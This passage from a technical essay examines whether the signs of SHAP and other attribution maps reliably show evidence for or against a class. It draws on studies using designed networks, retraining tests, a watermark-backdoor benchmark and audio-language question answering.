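If an interaction involves 100 pixels in a region and one feature outside it, the region's share of the interaction falls from 99% when its pixels are treated as separate features to 50% when the region is treated as one feature. The two shares are equal only if the interaction involves just one pixel in the region or nothing outside it.

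Counting only the orders in which $a$ and $b$ enter consecutively makes the two maps agree. Each pixel then gets −0.025, and the two add up to the superpixel's −0.05. Game theorists call this the Owen value. The SHAP library's Partition explainer applies it to a hierarchy of regions, so the colour of each pixel depends partly on that hierarchy.

### Unfamiliar fills and too few samples

A masked photograph can look unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Suppose a strip of road counts slightly against "dog", so that replacing it with grass would raise the score by 0.02. If the software paints the strip black instead, and the black shape scores 0.05 lower than grass would, uncovering the road raises the score by 0.03. The road then gets a positive contribution because the black fill lowers the score more than the road does. Any fill that lowers the score makes the regions it covers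 look more favourable, and a fill that raises the score has the opposite effect.

Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) defend masking in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*. They argue that pixels don't cause one another, because covering part of an image leaves the rest unchanged, and that a photograph with a patch of colour over it is still a valid image. This is a good reason to regard every coalition as possible. But a valid image can still be unfamiliar to the classifier, and the SHAP values include any effect the patch itself has on the classifier's output.

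Even a grid of 49 superpixels has more than 500 trillion coalitions, so SHAP values are estimated from a sample, which adds another error. One common estimator picks a random order, adds the features one at a time, removes them in the same order, and averages each feature's two contributions. If features interact only in pairs, a single pass gives the exact SHAP values.

The three pixels above have a three-way interaction, so one pass doesn't give $a$ its correct value of +0.025. It gives +0.125 if $a$ comes first or last in the order, and −0.175 if $a$ comes in the middle. The average of five passes has the wrong sign with a probability of 21%, and 200 passes bring this below 1%. The three pixels' attributions add up to exactly 0.25 in every pass.

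With only three pixels, one can compute all eight scores. But on a grid of 49 superpixels, each pass takes 99 evaluations, so a budget of 500 covers only five passes. Large values usually stay much the same despite the resulting noise, but small ones, shown in pale colours, may not. The plot doesn't show which of them would change in a second run.

### Networks with known evidence

To test a sign, we need to know what in an image counts for the class and what counts against it. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) showed that designing the images isn't enough to know this. They made a dataset of two images, one for each class, and put one object in the centre of each image and another near the edge. A network learned to tell the two images apart perfectly. It was still always right when shown only the objects near the edge, but did no better than guessing when shown only the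 central ones. An attribution map that left the central object blank would therefore have described this network correctly, even though it didn't match the design of the images.

Zhang and colleagues therefore also designed the network, setting its weights by hand. The images contain four patches of different colours on a dark grey background. The network counts the pixels of each colour, uses the counts as logits and converts them to probabilities, so the correct class is the most common colour. Every pixel of that colour is evidence for the class, every pixel of the other patch colours is evidence against it, and the background is neutral.

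Exact SHAP values would have the right signs here if hidden pixels were filled with dark grey. Uncovering a pixel of the winning colour adds 1 to the winning logit and changes no other logit, so it raises the winning probability whatever else is visible. Uncovering a pixel of a rival colour always lowers that probability. Each pixel's marginal contributions therefore all have the same sign, and so does any average of them.

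Because exact values are out of reach for such images, Zhang and colleagues tested the layer-by-layer approximation, Deep SHAP. They scaled each map to lie between −1 and 1 and compared each pixel's attribution $a_j$ with its known evidence $g_j$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |a_j|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |g_j|}$$

Precision is the share of the attribution that falls on the right pixels, and recall measures how fully the map covers them. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, and Zhang and colleagues set the passing score at 0.5.

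| Attributions | Pixels that should receive them | Deep SHAP's F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| All, ignoring sign | All four patch colours | Above 0.5 (pass) |
| Positive only | Winning colour | Below 0.5 (fail) |
| Negative only | Rival colours | Below 0.5 (fail) |

Deep SHAP found the coloured pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it can identify relevant features but isn't effective at determining the direction of their contribution.

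The pass mark doesn't correspond to a particular rate of wrong signs, though. Suppose a map has full-strength scores on exactly the coloured pixels, with each sign set by a coin flip. If the winning colour made up 40% of the coloured pixels, the map would score 0.44 on the positive test and 0.55 on the negative one. Fainter scores would lower the recall and could make the map fail both tests. Deep SHAP's two failures therefore don't imply that its signs were worse than coin flips.

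The cause of the errors is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues gave Deep SHAP a black reference instead of a dark grey one. The two shades look almost alike, but the network was built to react unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as trained networks can with unfamiliar inputs. The wrong signs could come from Deep SHAP's approximation, the black reference or both. They don't come from efficiency or Shapley's averaging, since exact Shapley values computed with the right reference would have no such errors.

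Other results on the same images depended on the fill or the grouping of pixels. Integrated Gradients passed with the dark grey reference and failed with the black one, which made it colour the empty background red and blue at random. Hiding small squares one at a time also passed only when the fill matched the true background. LIME, which like Kernel SHAP fits a linear model to scores on masked copies of the image, failed with superpixels from one standard algorithm and passed with those from two others.

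Zhang and colleagues also applied Deep SHAP to VGG16, a network trained on photographs that is much more complex than the designed network, which counts colours. They found positive and negative values on neighbouring pixels of similar colour within one object. This resembles the error in the designed network, but nobody knows the true evidence in the photograph, and neighbouring pixels could have opposite effects on a real network.

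### What ranking tests can't detect

Most tests of attribution maps don't require known evidence. They remove pixels in order of attribution, from highest to lowest, and record how quickly the class score falls. Such a test can show whether the highest values belong to the most influential pixels, but not whether zero is in the right place. Adding the same number to every pixel's value leaves the order unchanged, even if it makes every negative value positive. The shifted values would violate efficiency, which the test also wouldn't detect.

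Removal tests aren't very reliable even for ranking attribution methods. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight methods by how well they found the positive evidence in the designed images, then ranked them again with three tests that change pixels. They report the agreement between the rankings on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

| Test | Network that reacts to unfamiliar colours | Network that ignores them |
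|---|---|---|
| Inserting pixels into a blank image | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deleting pixels from the image | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

With the network that reacts to unfamiliar colours, Deep SHAP came second of the eight methods in the deletion test and last in the insertion test. Chockler and colleagues raise a separate objection to deletion tests, arguing that a fast fall in the score reflects the quality of the model on certain types of images more than the quality of the explanation.

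### Blue pixels that identify the class

One remedy for unfamiliar masks is a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), in which researchers delete the pixels with the highest attributions from every image and retrain the network on what is left. If those pixels were the important ones, the retrained network should do badly. When Hooker and others introduced the test, many popular attribution methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

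Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, blame this partly on negative attributions. Deleting the pixels with the highest attributions first leaves the most negative ones in the image, and these can be very informative about the class. In their examples, the remaining pixels of a handwritten 7 look like a 1, and those of a 9 look like a 4.

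Deletion can even make negative pixels more informative. Suppose 30% of the photographs with grey fur show dogs and 70% show wolves. The fur has a negative attribution for "dog" and a positive one for "wolf", so the test deletes it from the wolf photographs and leaves it in the dog photographs. Every remaining photograph with grey fur now shows a dog, and the retrained network can recognise dogs by a feature that originally had a negative attribution for "dog". Cai and colleagues prove this result in general for features that two or more classes share.

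They also give a condition for a feature to raise a class's logit but lower its probability, as the fur did for "dog" in the earlier example with three classes. If the feature adds $\xi_y$ to the logit of class $y$, the condition is

$$1 < e^{\xi_y} < \mathbb{E}_{y^* \neq y}\left[e^{\xi_{y^*}}\right]$$

where the average is over the rival classes, weighted by their probabilities without the feature. For the fur, $e^2$ is 7.4, and the average of $e^3$ for "wolf" and 1 for "cat" is 10.5. The fur does favour "dog", but by less than it favours the average rival.

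Cai and colleagues retrained networks on images with 90% of the pixels removed, on three datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST) and two sets of colour photographs (CIFAR-10 and STL-10). For Integrated Gradients, the networks had these accuracies:

| Pixels left in each image | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.0% | 94.4% | 80.9% |
| A random 10% | 78.6% | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| The 10% with the lowest attributions | 97.0% | 79.5% | 60.7% |
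| The 10% with the highest attributions | 99.0% | 83.9% | 72.0% |

On MNIST, the lowest-ranked tenth of the pixels was almost as useful as the highest-ranked tenth, and far more useful than a random tenth. The pattern was weaker on CIFAR-10. So a viewer can't treat blue pixels as irrelevant. The results are consistent with blue pixels being evidence for a rival class, but they don't show that the signs are right, because the test again uses only the pixels' rank order.

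The accuracies may also be too high, because the attributions used to select the pixels are for a particular class, so the shape of the masked area can itself reveal the class to the new network. For example, the network might detect a digit's outline from the positions of the masked pixels.

Cai and colleagues suggest keeping the highest-ranked pixels instead of deleting them, or deleting pixels by the absolute size of their attributions. They tried the second approach while retraining only the last layer of each network. Accuracy fell to 11% on MNIST, compared with 33% for random deletion, and to 13% on STL-10, compared with 15%. On CIFAR-10, there was no clear difference between deleting by absolute size (20%) and deleting at random (19%). They tested only gradient-based attribution methods, whose signs can differ from those of SHAP.

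### Signed and absolute values in a backdoor test

In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) trained a network with a backdoor so that they would know part of the evidence in a photograph without designing the whole network. They stamped a faint watermark, which they call the trigger, on some of the training images and gave all of those images the same wrong label. The network learned to assign that label whenever the watermark was present.

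They then explained the wrong label for a stamped photograph and selected the pixels with the highest attributions, as many as the trigger contained. They replaced these with the corresponding pixels from the unstamped photograph. If the map is good, the selected pixels should include most of the trigger, and the network should predict the correct class again. This replacement also avoids most of the problem with fills, because every repaired image combines pixels from two nearly identical photographs.

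Yang and colleagues ran this test with both the signed attributions and their absolute values, on small colour photographs, traffic signs and ImageNet photographs. All three methods based on plain gradients did better with absolute values on every dataset. Integrated Gradients and similar methods depended less on absolute values when the images were darker, and so closer to a black reference. For Grad-CAM, which produces coarse maps from a network's internal features, the results changed little either way.

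Taking absolute values can help only if some trigger pixels have large negative values. For a gradient, such values can be correct. If the trigger contains a dark line, brightening the line weakens the trigger, so the gradient is negative even though the line is evidence for the target label. The result is therefore a reason not to read the sign of a gradient as support or opposition. It is weak evidence about SHAP, which Yang and colleagues left out because of the computation it requires and because they consider methods of this type unreliable.

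The same images would make a good test of SHAP's signs. With the unstamped photograph as the reference, every pixel outside the trigger is the same in both images and must get zero. By efficiency, the trigger pixels' values must then sum to the whole rise in the score, which is positive. The test would measure how many individual trigger pixels, or groups of them, still got negative (blue) values.

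### Do signs point to the correct answer?

In *TRACE*, Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026) directly compared the signs of attributions with correct answers, using sound instead of images. They assembled 10-second scenes from separate recordings, so they knew exactly when each sound occurred. They then asked yes-or-no questions of five audio-language models, which answer written questions about recordings. The questions were about whether a sound occurred, how often it did, and the order of two sounds.

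The features were 20 half-second windows, and removed windows were replaced with silence. The payoff was the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", which has a fixed zero, unlike a single logit. A window with a positive value therefore pushed the model towards "yes".

For the windows containing the sound in question, Morais and colleagues measured the share of the clip's attribution that was positive and subtracted the share that was negative. The result should be positive if the correct answer is yes and negative if it is no.

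| Question and correct answer | Expected sign | Model answered correctly | Model answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sound occur? Yes | + | +0.420 | +0.098 |
| Order of sounds, yes | + | +0.166 | −0.026 |
| Order of sounds, no | − | −0.051 | +0.112 |

The signs were correct in all three rows when the models were right. When the models got the order wrong, the signs reversed. When they missed a sound that was present, the net value was smaller but still positive.

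Efficiency accounts for part of this pattern. The values of all 20 windows sum to the model's score for the clip minus its score for silence. If the model's prediction is "no" for silence and "yes" for the clip, the total must be positive, wherever the sounds are. The signs therefore tend to agree with the model's prediction, and they agree with the correct answer largely when that prediction is correct. A missed sound can also have a positive value, because it can move the score towards "yes" without moving it far enough to change the prediction.

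Counting questions didn't follow the pattern. When the correct answer was no, the net value was +0.019, and only two of the five models had the expected negative sign. Morais and colleagues point out that a count is a property of a set of sounds, so we shouldn't expect any single bark to push the answer in a consistent direction. Order is similar, since a bark two seconds into the clip is evidence that the dog came first only if the door slams later. This may be why the net values for order are smaller than those for the presence of a sound.

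The models usually located the relevant sound. In 67–73% of their incorrect answers, the windows containing it had more attribution per second than the clip as a whole. Morais and colleagues then split all such cases, from right and wrong answers alike, by whether the dominant sign argued for the correct answer. For Qwen3-Omni, the most accurate model, it did so in about two-thirds of them. For Audio Flamingo Next, the least accurate, it did so in slightly less than half. (The paper describes its sign convention in two different ways, so these shares are less certain than the net values.)

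None of this shows that SHAP misdescribed the models, because an accurate explanation of a mistaken model can have signs that point away from the truth, as with the ruler beside a skin lesion. This test alone can't distinguish such cases from errors caused by sampling or by the unnatural silences. Morais and colleagues used 200 evaluations per question, which is fewer than five passes through the windows, so they draw conclusions only from averages over thousands of questions.

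All of these tests compare attributions with a model or a known answer, not with what viewers conclude from the colours. The data scientists in the study by Kaur and others worked with tables, not images. A study of red and blue maps could use an image like the two-patch example, where patch 1 raises the probability on average but lowers it in the complete image. Asking viewers how covering the patch would change the probability would show whether they take red to mean the average effect or the effect in the complete image.

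### Explanations without signs

Chockler and colleagues avoid the question of signs by looking for a small set of pixels that is enough for the classification. Their tool, ReX, keeps those pixels and replaces all the others with values from a fixed source. The set counts as an explanation if the classifier still outputs the same class and no smaller part of the set is enough to produce it. Finding the smallest possible set is too slow, so ReX finds a sufficient set that is close to minimal.

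ReX's explanations cover 3–5% of the image on average, and less than 1% for a photograph of a ladybird. An abductive explanation would probably need far more of the image. ReX can find such small explanations because it tests them only against its own replacement values, so different replacement values could give a different explanation.

Chockler and colleagues report that ReX produced smaller explanations than the other black-box tools they tested, which use only a classifier's inputs and outputs. They also report that it did better on insertion tests and overlapped less with irrelevant parts of the image. These are measures of size and location. Kernel SHAP and GradientSHAP, an estimator that uses gradients, give every feature a signed number instead of selecting a set. To compare sizes, their maps must first be turned into sets, for example by uncovering pixels from the highest value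 down until the classifier predicts the original class again, which uses the order of the values but not their signs.

A sufficient set can also contain regions that SHAP would colour blue. If the classifier in the three-pixel example outputs "dog" at a score of 0.60 or more, only the complete image is sufficient for that label. Pixels $a$ and $b$ are then necessary, although together they form a superpixel with a SHAP value of −0.05. ReX shows that the label requires both pixels, but not that they lower the score when the third is hidden.

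The least core, which Nagarajan and colleagues propose for photographs with distracting objects, keeps both the signs and efficiency, but its values still depend on how pixels are grouped. In the three-pixel example, the least core can give every group at least what it is worth alone, and it then makes the smallest surplus as large as possible. It gives the three separate pixels +0.025, +0.025 and +0.20, and it gives the superpixel and $c$ −0.05 and +0.30. These equal the Shapley values, so merging the two pixels into a superpixel reverses their sign under both methods.
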